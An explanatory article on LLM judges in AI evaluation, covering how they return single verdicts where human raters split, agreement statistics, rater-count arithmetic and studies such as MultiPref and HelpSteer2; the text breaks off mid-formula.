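# LLM judges and divided human preferences: why an automated judge picks a winner where people split

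## How an LLM judge works and what it means for people to split

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of AI systems in place of a human rater. The name comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a way to evaluate chat assistants on open-ended requests with no answer key, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. People can rate such responses, but their ratings are slow and expensive to collect. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

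*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes using an LLM as a judge as a default for evaluating "everything from translation to dialogue". Benchmark builders use a judge to grade responses to a fixed set of prompts. Leaderboards combine these grades, often into a win rate, the proportion of prompts on which one system's response beats another's. Developers also train new models on judges' verdicts where they would once have paid people for preference labels. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls this use "learning from AI feedback" and lists it alongside automatic evaluation.

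On many prompts, people disagree about which response is better, but the judge usually names a winner anyway. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a position paper on disagreement between human raters, lists this among the ways AI development reduces a range of opinions to one answer.

### One judging call

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. One prompt in the dataset is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" Response A runs to 356 words and works through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. Response B takes 53 words and says that it depends on the person's preference.

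In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator combines instructions, the prompt and both responses into a single text and sends it to the judge. The default instructions that Zheng and colleagues published ask the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The instructions also tell it to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". A script can extract this code, which the evaluator takes as the judge's single verdict on the item.

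Under those instructions, the judge must decide which assistant did better and be "as objective as possible". They don't cover who will read the responses or how many readers might judge them differently. The model computes probabilities for the possible verdicts (the judgement distribution) before it produces one, but an evaluator who reads only the code doesn't see them.

The code for a tie is optional, and if the evaluator leaves it out, the judge has to pick a winner. With the code, the judge can declare the two responses equally good, but that is a claim about the responses and may have little to do with whether people are divided over them.

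The other main format is the pointwise score, where the judge sees one response at a time and grades it on a scale. Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10; Li and colleagues tried 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The evaluator then compares two scores to find a winner. If the long necklace answer, A, gets 8 and the short one gets 7, A wins, and equal scores make a tie. Pointwise scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many systems to compare. Ten systems make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, whereas the number of single grades grows only in proportion to the number of systems. But a grade may miss small differences that show up when the judge sees both responses side by side. Grades also vary when the same judge rates the same response repeatedly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings of each response from the same judge and found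 that at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most frequent score.

Pairwise judges have a different problem, position bias, which is a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or, less often, second). In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, and each time described that answer as more detailed. The standard precaution is an order swap, in which the evaluator runs the comparison twice with the responses in opposite positions and records a win only if the same response wins both times. Conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Evaluators can instead assign positions at random and rely on the bias cancelling out over many items.

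### Fifty-five to forty-five

Suppose a hundred people from the population whose opinion the evaluator cares about compare the two necklace responses. Fifty-five prefer the long answer, A, and forty-five prefer the short one, so A's vote share is 55%. Suppose also that the judge compares the responses once in each order and picks A both times.

Suppose instead that ninety-five people prefer A and five prefer B. The judge again returns "A", the only useful answer available to it. The verdict has three possible values, but the number of people who prefer A can take any of 101, from zero to a hundred, so an evaluator who has only the verdict cannot work out that number.

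In the first case, the verdict "A" is reasonable if somebody must pick one response for everyone, because A pleases more people. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which has to issue one binding ruling even when its judges disagree. But a court that rules by majority also records the dissenting opinions, so later readers know how the judges divided. The verdict "A" includes no such record, so a developer who trains a model to write like response A because it won cannot tell whether this will disappoint five people in a hundred or forty-five.

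Human ratings are also often reduced to a single answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of checking a judge. Several people rate each item, the evaluator reduces their ratings to one label, and the judge is scored on how often it matches that label. If the evaluator keeps the most common answer, it is called the majority label. A human label treated as the correct answer is called a gold label. The two are often the same, but a gold label can also come from a single rater. Xu and colleagues point out that major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or publish only a consensus.

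For the necklace prompt, the majority label is A whether A gets 55 votes or 95. The judge's "A" counts as correct in both cases, so comparing it with the majority label doesn't reveal that one item was nearly even. A split item is one where a substantial share of people prefer each side, as in the 55–45 case. The evaluator decides how large a share counts as substantial, and should state that threshold and whose votes were counted.

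### Why people's ratings differ

A 55 to 45 split does not show why people disagreed, and the evaluator may need to respond quite differently depending on the reason.

Some differences between raters are mistakes. A rater misreads the instructions, loses concentration by the sixtieth item or clicks the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes this as noise, meaning variation that hides the true label. Better training, clearer guidelines and a better interface reduce it. If ten of the forty-five votes for the short necklace answer were misclicks, there would be no reason to preserve them.

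Other differences arise because the prompt or the rating criterion has more than one reasonable reading. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a type of database server. One response introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints the database's command prompt and waits for input. Both follow the instruction, but they interpret it differently. Guerdan and colleagues note that people may reasonably disagree about whether a longer answer is more "helpful", and that whether a remark is "toxic" can depend on the cultural setting. Tasks that look like plain logic can also be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues cite an item in which 100 people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence about technological advances in general. Eighty-two said that it follows,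 17 called it neutral and one saw a contradiction, because they understood the relation between electronics and technology differently.

People also split because of lasting differences in taste or values. Two people can read the necklace prompt identically and still prefer different answers, because one likes a thorough list and the other likes brevity. People can also differ over a refried beans recipe in the style of *Jabberwocky* or, with more at stake, over a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejects the premise and the other offers suggestions. Better guidelines will not make these people agree, because they could only lead some of them to report a preference they do not have.

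Ambiguity is easy to mistake for error, especially when the gold label is a shared consensus. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to carry a "wrong" label when measured against that consensus. When labels were measured against each rater's own standard, ambiguous items had lower odds of error than other items (an odds ratio of 0.68). Many of the apparent mistakes were therefore probably labels that the raters themselves stood by. The ninefold figure needs some caution because the analysis identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, which partly builds in the link, but this doesn't explain the reversal as easily.

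Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that under their model an evaluator cannot use the votes alone to tell these cases apart if each vote is anonymous and everyone must choose a side. They also show what extra data would help. The table applies their model to the necklace prompt, with three imagined populations that all produce the same 55–45 vote.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves |
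|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing A with a 55% chance each time | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 55% always prefer A and 45% always prefer B | 49.5% | 0% |
| 10% always prefer A and 90% have no preference, so they choose at random | 49.5% | 45% |

The first column of percentages is the same for every population, while the second varies, and the gap between them measures how much of the disagreement persists. If a vote for A scores +1 and a vote for B scores −1, each person has an average score over many askings, and the gap equals half the variance of those averages across people. In the population with fixed preferences, the averages are +1 for 55% of people and −1 for 45%, which gives a variance of 0.99 and a gap of 0.495. Where everyone wavers alike, the averages are all the same and the gap is zero. Identifying the people with no preference also requires letting raters answer "neither".

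This result is theoretical, and Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. It assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first, so an unsure rater who remembers the item and repeats the earlier vote will appear to have a firm preference. Repeating the question also cannot separate a stable taste from a stable reading of an ambiguous prompt, since a person who interprets "Pretend you are a postgresql server" one way today will probably interpret it the same way next week. Separating the two requires asking raters for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) does this, using raters' explanations and their later checks of their own labels to tell errors from plausible differences. Some cases remain doubtful even then, and Xu and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved.

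### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Evaluators usually sum up how well raters agree in one number, an agreement statistic. The plain percentage of matching labels is misleading, because two people who chose at random between A and B would match about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

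kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of responses, each chooses A 50 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for both choosing A plus 0.5 × 0.5 for both choosing B, or 0.5. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

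The correction for chance depends on how often the raters use each label. If both chose A on 80 of the 100 pairs and still agreed on 70, chance agreement would rise to 0.68 and kappa would fall to about 0.06. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each label was used. For graded ratings, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the balanced example, observed disagreement is 0.30 and expected disagreement is very nearly 0.50, so alpha is also about 0.40. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores. This suits preference data, where different people often rate different items.

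Neither number shows why raters disagree. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that alpha, like the kappa measures, does not distinguish systematic differences between raters from random ones. Yet evaluators often read a low value as a sign of poor work. One common scale, which *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* sets out for medical ratings, classes any value below 0.4 as poor reliability. Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, which is poor on that scale.

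Suppose every item in a set splits 55 to 45, with half the items leaning towards A and half towards B, and the raters make no mistakes. Two people drawn at random agree on 50.5% of the items, and kappa is 0.01. If the majorities stay the same but every item splits 95 to 5, they agree on 90.5% and kappa is 0.81. A judge that always sides with the majority returns the same verdicts in both cases.

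## How often people split, why, and how many raters it takes to see it

Counting split items requires several people's separate votes on each item. Zhang and colleagues obtained these votes for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses and HelpSteer2 about 12,000. Most of the prompts are requests that real users typed into chatbots.

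### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Four people compared each MultiPref pair. Each person either declared a tie or chose a response and marked the preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters per pair scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues turned those scores into preferences by subtracting one from the other, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

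A pair counts as diverging if its raters disagree about which response is better, unless nobody expressed more than a slight preference. This describes 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The weighted kappa for agreement between raters is higher in HelpSteer2 (0.389) than in MultiPref (0.268), but still poor on the medical scale.

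The HelpSteer2 figures come from a fuller version of the dataset than the original release. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original, with about 10,000 pairs, leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who used it would have seen fewer split items than the raters produced.

### How far the rate depends on the definition

MultiPref looks more divided than HelpSteer2 under the looser rule and less divided under the stricter one. Neither rule directly measures how evenly people split, because both also depend on how strongly people prefer an answer. If four people rate the two necklace answers and split 2–2, the pair doesn't count as diverging when all four preferences are slight. If they split 3–1 and all four preferences are significant, the pair counts under both rules.

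The treatment of ties can matter just as much. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 people on a graduate computer science course to label 720 pairs of responses, with two people per pair. The two gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) on 59% of pairs, so they disagreed on 41%. Disagreement falls to 19% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found a wider gap between the two measures when people compared the output of systems that generate research ideas. They gave identical answers 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time, because many of the mismatches involved a tie.

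The rating format also affects which pairs look contested. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters compared responses directly and also scored each one separately from 1 to 5. Overall agreement was similar (a weighted kappa of 0.40 for direct comparison and 0.38 for separate scores), but only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. The format could therefore explain some of the difference between MultiPref, where people compared responses directly, and HelpSteer2, where they scored each one. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, their raters and the number of raters per pair, so the 39% and 24% figures don't measure the same thing.

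### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four broad classes. The table shows the percentage of diverging pairs to which each cause applied.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
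| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

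The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The database-server prompt belongs to the first class. In one response-style example, a user asks for the difference between Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots. One response is a numbered list, and the other is organised under headings. In a refusal example, a user asks about designing a video game in which players overthrow the US government. One response declines, and the other calls the question fascinating and starts designing the game. In the error class, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group (a number whose powers produce all the others in the group). One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't solve the problem. A rater who doesn't know this may prefer that response.

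Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Studies that report only an average can easily hide this, because raters tend to favour longer responses overall. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The two zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect a difference in prompts, since MultiPref includes requests about harmful behaviour from an Anthropic dataset.

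These percentages come from a small sample. Even with 100 pairs, an observed 14% is compatible with a true share from about 9% to 22%, and an observed 24% with one from about 17% to 33%. Identifying the causes also takes interpretation, and even the people who wrote the list of causes agreed only moderately on how to apply it. Three of them independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset, and their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the whole set of causes had to match. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

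### Asking the same people again

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75% of disagreements.

The taxonomy cannot settle this, because it has no category for raters' mistakes. Its error class, at 14% and 24%, covers errors in the responses, which raters may overlook or weigh differently. If a tired rater clicks the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer, the pair will look like a disagreement about length. Most pairs differ in some way that could divide people, so a researcher who reads them afterwards will usually find a plausible cause, even if it didn't influence the raters.

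A more direct test is to show the same pair to the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants compared an answer that used their stored personal details with one that did not, and ten of them came back three days later to judge 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable to use and tested their models only on the clear ones.

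This inconsistency could produce disagreement even among people who share the same preference. Suppose each person has a settled preference but reports the opposite with probability e. Two reports from the same person match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives e = 0.2. If everybody prefers A to B, a fifth of the votes would still go to B, and four raters would fail to agree on 59% of such pairs, compared with 39% in MultiPref.

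This calculation probably overstates the noise in MultiPref. It counts a rater who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" as failing to repeat the earlier preference, though that is a smaller change than a reversal. It also spreads raters' mistakes evenly over all pairs, but people waver most on close pairs, and Zhang and colleagues' rule removes pairs with only slight preferences. With 75 judgments from ten people, the true rate of repetition could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. Still, the result shows that a high rate of disagreement doesn't by itself rule out noise.

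In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, each rater's preference stayed the same on 60% of pairs when they switched from direct comparison to separate scores. Two different people who both used direct comparison agreed on 59%. By percentage agreement, then, people differed from their own earlier answers about as often as from someone else's. The kappas were further apart, at 0.50 for the same person and 0.40 for two people, so lasting differences between people could explain more of the disagreement than the percentages suggest. Some of the changes in a person's own answers may also not be noise, because the new format may have led people to judge the responses on different grounds.

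*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. People rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and different raters agreed only weakly about overall similarity, with an alpha of 0.373. But when raters saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This suggests that raters had fairly stable but different standards. However, they were judging similarity rather than preference, and a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

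The claim that most splits are not noise is therefore plausible but unproven. Most of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues read contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but showing that this explains the votes would require asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again. Until then, the stricter counts of 11% and 15% are safer estimates of real disagreement than 39% and 24%, because a wavering rater is less likely to switch from one significant preference to the opposite one. Even these counts may include some noise, since about a quarter of the "much better" judgments in the memory study didn't repeat.

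### What three, four or ten raters can detect

Suppose raters make no mistakes, there are no ties, and a share p of the population prefers A. If an evaluator picks k raters at random, the probability that they all agree is p^k + (1 − p)^k. The table gives this probability for three populations.

| Population | 3 raters | 4 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 25% | 13% | 6% | 0.2% |
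| 80–20 | 52% | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 95–5 | 86% | 81% | 77% | 60% |

Three raters will all agree on a quarter of the items that divide the population exactly in half, making that quarter look uncontroversial. They will also disagree on 48% of items that divide people 80–20 and 14% of items that divide them 95–5, making those items look more divided than they are. Suppose a dataset has 100 items where people divide 55–45 and 400 where they divide 95–5. Three raters will disagree on about 74 of the first group and 57 of the second, so nearly half of the apparent splits will come from items on which almost everyone agrees.

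The majority label is also unreliable on the close items. If 55% of people prefer the long necklace answer, a majority of three raters will prefer the short one 43% of the time. With five raters, this still happens 41% of the time.

More raters help only if the evaluator stops treating any dissent as a split, because ten raters will disagree on 40% of 95–5 items. If the evaluator instead requires at least three votes on each side, ten raters will show a split on 87% of 55–45 items, 32% of 80–20 items and 1% of 95–5 items. Ten votes can therefore separate nearly even items from very lopsided ones, but they give only a rough estimate of the vote share. For an evenly split item, the 95% margin of error is about ±31 percentage points with ten raters and ±10 points with a hundred.

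Some questions can't be answered with very few raters, no matter how many items there are. In one imaginary dataset, people split 88–12 on every item. In another, they split 50–50 on 42% of items and agree completely on the rest.

| What the evaluator sees | 88–12 on every item | 50–50 on 42% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters disagree | 32% | 32% |
| Four raters disagree | 40% | 37% |
| Four raters divide 2–2 | 7% | 16% |
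| Ten raters, with at least three votes on each side | 11% | 38% |

If a rater prefers A with probability p, the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p) with two raters and 3p(1 − p) with three. When the labels A and B are arbitrary, both designs reveal only the average of p(1 − p) over the items, which is the same in the two datasets. A fourth rater adds information because the evaluator can count how many votes split 2–2 and how many split 3–1. These counts are more useful than the overall disagreement rate. Leaving aside ties and strength of preference, MultiPref's 39% could come from either kind of dataset, one with a modest minority on every pair or one with an even division on fewer than half of them.

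### More items or more raters per item

With 1,000 ratings, an evaluator can have 1,000 items rated once each or 100 items rated ten times each. The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

If the aim is one system's average score, more items are better. Suppose N items each get K independent ratings, for a total of B = N × K. The variance of the average is then

(K × variance between items + variance between raters on the same item) / B

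With B fixed, raising K can only increase this variance, so one rating per item is the best choice. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) also recommend one rating per item for machine translation when the total number of ratings is fixed. They used nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments by professional translators, and simulated repeated studies to see how often a second study would confirm the significant differences between systems found in the first. They caution that the advice might change for tasks where raters and items vary in different proportions.

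A design with one rater per item can't detect splits, because that takes at least two ratings of the same item. The variance of an item's estimated vote share is p(1 − p) / K, where p is the true share and K is the number of raters per item. This doesn't depend on the number of items, so adding a thousand more items leaves the evaluator just as uncertain about the necklace prompt.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested the choice by simulation. They modelled the spread of human answers in five sets of labels on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets, then simulated two systems. System A's answers followed the same distribution as the human answers on each item, while System B's distribution was partly random. They asked how many ratings an evaluator would need to detect that A was better, trying total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings,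 with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

The answer depended on the measure used to compare the systems. Accuracy checks only whether a system's most common answer matches the most common human answer, while total variation compares the proportions of all answers. If people divide 55–45 and a system's answers divide 95–5, accuracy counts a match, but total variation, as Pandita and colleagues calculate it, gives an error of |0.95 − 0.55| + |0.05 − 0.45| = 0.8. As Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the practical result in *Building better AI benchmarks*, evaluators should generally use more items to check systems against the majority vote, and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

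For every dataset, at least one measure needed a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer, and this smallest budget almost always involved more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few. An earlier study of seven datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses spread over more items.

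These simulations treat every rating as independent, but in practice one person rates many items, and an unusually strict rater may be strict on all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with real ratings and tracked who gave each one. On a set of social media comments labelled in batches, the number of ratings needed to compare systems by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On a set of 350 chatbot conversations, two of the measures that use the full range of answers still needed 1,000 ratings, but the number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100.

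None of these datasets contains preferences between two responses, so the exact numbers may not apply to MultiPref or to a chatbot leaderboard. The reason for the trade-off still applies, because it follows from the arithmetic. An evaluator might try to save money by collecting three votes on every item and sending only the 2–1 results to more raters, but this would miss the quarter of 50–50 items on which the first three raters agree.

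### More countries and more varied responses

Votes can only reveal disagreement about the responses people are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces two secular answers, the votes won't show this disagreement.

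The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four responses. The researchers had selected three of these to cover the two ends and the middle of a known difference in values, such as traditional versus secular outlooks. The fourth was a language model's default answer. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each end, so the disagreement didn't depend on pooling different countries.

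The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. When they sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values. This rose to 60% when they asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values. So the rate of disagreement depends on the responses as well as on the prompt and the raters. The 39% in MultiPref may understate how often people would split if the responses differed more.

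Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. PRISM, an earlier dataset designed to include diverse opinions, has one rater per prompt. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the Community Alignment comparisons, so researchers don't have to infer the reasons from the responses alone. But raters chose one response out of four, so the votes don't directly show how people would split between two responses. And since the researchers deliberately made the responses differ, the amount of disagreement in this dataset can't be used to estimate how often people disagree about ordinary pairs.

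On some tasks, people hardly split at all. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated a set of 300 responses. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939. When human ratings are this close, a judge that gives very different scores is probably wrong, and its scores can't reflect an overlooked minority view. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three in-house raters with specific training and guidelines all gave the same score 81% of the time. This figure needs more caution. The paper reports it partly to avoid the problems that very uneven labels cause for chance-corrected statistics, but uneven labels also make raters agree more often by chance. If three people each gave the same popular score 93% of the time at random, they would all agree on about 80% of items.

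## What a single judge does when people are split

A judge that is allowed to call a tie can avoid naming a winner. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge does this when people disagree. They grouped response pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by how much the human raters agreed, ran a judge on the pairs, and counted how often it named a winner in each group.

### The winner-rate experiment

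The judge's instructions came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests that users had typed into the Chatbot Arena website. The published Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it, and then give one of five verdicts: A or B is significantly better, A or B is slightly better, or the two tie. Zhang and colleagues don't name the model they used as the judge. They mention GPT-4o only in other roles, so readers can't tell which model the results describe.

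| Group | MultiPref pairs | Judge named a winner | HelpSteer2 pairs | Judge named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 127 | 73.1% | 298 | 64.6% |
| Most raters saw a tie | 141 | 42.6% | 117 | 51.9% |
| Raters diverged | 178 | 73.8% | 147 | 57.3% |
| Raters diverged strongly (part of the row above) | 74 | 76.0% | 69 | 65.0% |

The first row covers pairs where no rater rejected the response that most raters chose, though some may have called a tie. Diverging pairs are defined as earlier, and the last row covers pairs where some raters significantly preferred A and others significantly preferred B. The pair counts come from the same paper's test of reward models, which used the same groups. Most of the judge's percentages aren't exact fractions of these counts (no whole number out of 178 gives 73.8%), so the judge may have seen a slightly different set, and the margins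 of error below are approximate.

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when raters were split as when they agreed (a difference of 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of about ±10). It named a winner 31 points less often (also ±10) on pairs that people called ties. The judge called a tie on more than half of those pairs, so a near-total failure to call ties cannot explain why it named winners so often on split pairs.

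HelpSteer2 gives weaker support. The judge named a winner on diverging pairs 7 points (±10) less often than on pairs with an agreed winner, and 5 points (±12) more often than on ties. Neither gap is clearly different from zero, so the judge might treat split pairs like clear wins, like ties, or like something in between. It also called a tie on over a third of the pairs with an agreed winner and named a winner on over half of the pairs that people had scored equally. If a judge barely distinguishes clear wins from ties, we can learn little from its behaviour on split pairs. The human labels may partly explain this, because HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately, and someone who slightly preferred A could still have given both responses a 4.

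The strongly diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 do fit the claim. The judge named a winner on 65.0% of them, almost exactly the rate for pairs where people agreed on a winner. If the pair counts in the table apply, the rate on the other 78 diverging pairs was only about 50%, close to the rate for ties. The judge may have been more decisive where people felt strongly on both sides, but these groups are too small to show that.

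Reward models showed a similar difference between the datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained some based on Llama 3 8B to predict the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. Models trained on majority labels gave their favoured response an average probability of 0.80 on diverging MultiPref pairs, 0.79 on agreed pairs and 0.66 on ties. On HelpSteer2 the averages were 0.72, 0.75 and 0.67. The judge and the reward models both gave a clearer result on MultiPref, so the weaker result on HelpSteer2 may come from the dataset rather than the judge.

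Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges promote the majority preference, but the winner rate doesn't show whether the judge picked the same winner as the majority. The judge could have named a winner on 74% of the split pairs and sided with the minority on many of them. The rate also counts "slightly better" and "significantly better" alike, so it wouldn't change if the judge more often chose "slightly better" instead of "significantly better" on split pairs.

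### Refusals and clarifying questions

To see which responses the judge favours, Zhang and colleagues looked at diverging MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests. In some pairs, one response complied and the other refused. In others, both refused, but only one had a certain feature, such as advice to seek professional help. The table gives the results for the response described in each row.

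| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, while the other refuses | 68.4% | 18.4% | 13.2% |
| Refuses and encourages professional help | 76.7% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Refuses and prescribes a solution | 73.5% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Refuses and criticises the request or the user's values | 65.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Refuses with a clear statement that it can't comply | 22.0% | 70.7% | 7.3% |

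The 22.0% is what remains after losses and ties. The judge tended to favour compliance over refusal, and when both responses refused, it favoured the one that offered something further. A developer might reasonably train a system to decline harmful requests briefly and without a lecture. This judge would mark that system down on prompts where people disagree about the best response.

The samples were probably small. The percentages in the first row require at least 38 pairs, which would mean 26 wins, 7 losses and 5 ties. The minimum for the other rows is between 20 and 49. Even with 38 pairs, the first row's result is very unlikely to be chance. The preference for refusals that criticise the user is less certain. If it rests on 20 pairs, the judge chose the critical refusal 13 times and the other refusal 5 times, and a judge with no preference would produce a gap at least that large about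 one time in ten. The features also overlap. A refusal that recommends a counsellor is usually longer than one that only declines, so the judge may prefer longer responses.

It would help to know how the raters voted on the same pairs. If most of the comply-or-refuse pairs divide 3–1 in favour of complying, the judge is following the majority. If they mostly divide 2–2, the judge has a preference that the raters as a group don't share, and only in that case would it be biased relative to them. The published figures fit both possibilities.

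Zhang and colleagues found that a judge also preferred answers covering several readings of an ambiguous prompt to questions asking what the user meant. Given "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for example, a system could ask whether the user wants a description of the database or a simulated command line, or it could provide both. The researchers took underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out as written, and used responses from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B that CocoNot's own evaluation accepted. GPT-4o sorted the responses by strategy, and the judge scored each one separately out of 10. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

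This gap of about 1.5 points is the difference between the averages of two sets of responses. There are no human ratings to compare it with, so people might also prefer the fuller answer. The benefit of a clarifying question comes when the user replies and gets a better answer. A judge that scores a single turn, whether human or automated, can't see that benefit, so there is reason to expect some bias against clarifying questions. The researchers found the same preferences for complying and for answering without a question on WildBench, a public benchmark with its own judge.

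### Twenty-five raters per item

Four raters are too few to tell whether people split evenly or 80–20 on a pair of responses. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings per item, enough to estimate the vote share of an evenly split pair to within about 20 percentage points. They chose 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs, for a total of 31,250 ratings.

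The researchers then checked how well automated scores followed the average human rating. They tested four LLM judges, including GPT-4o and versions of Prometheus, an open model built for evaluation, along with six reward models and 56 ordinary language models. For the ordinary language models, the score was the probability each model gave to the response. All three kinds of evaluator correlated less well with human averages when responses were of similar quality and when raters disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues argue that this can distort training. If people rate two answers about equally on average but a reward model scores one much higher, training will push a system towards that answer even though people don't broadly prefer it.

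Some of the fall in correlation would happen even if the judge were just as accurate on these items. Suppose the judge's score equals the human average plus an unrelated error. The correlation is then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

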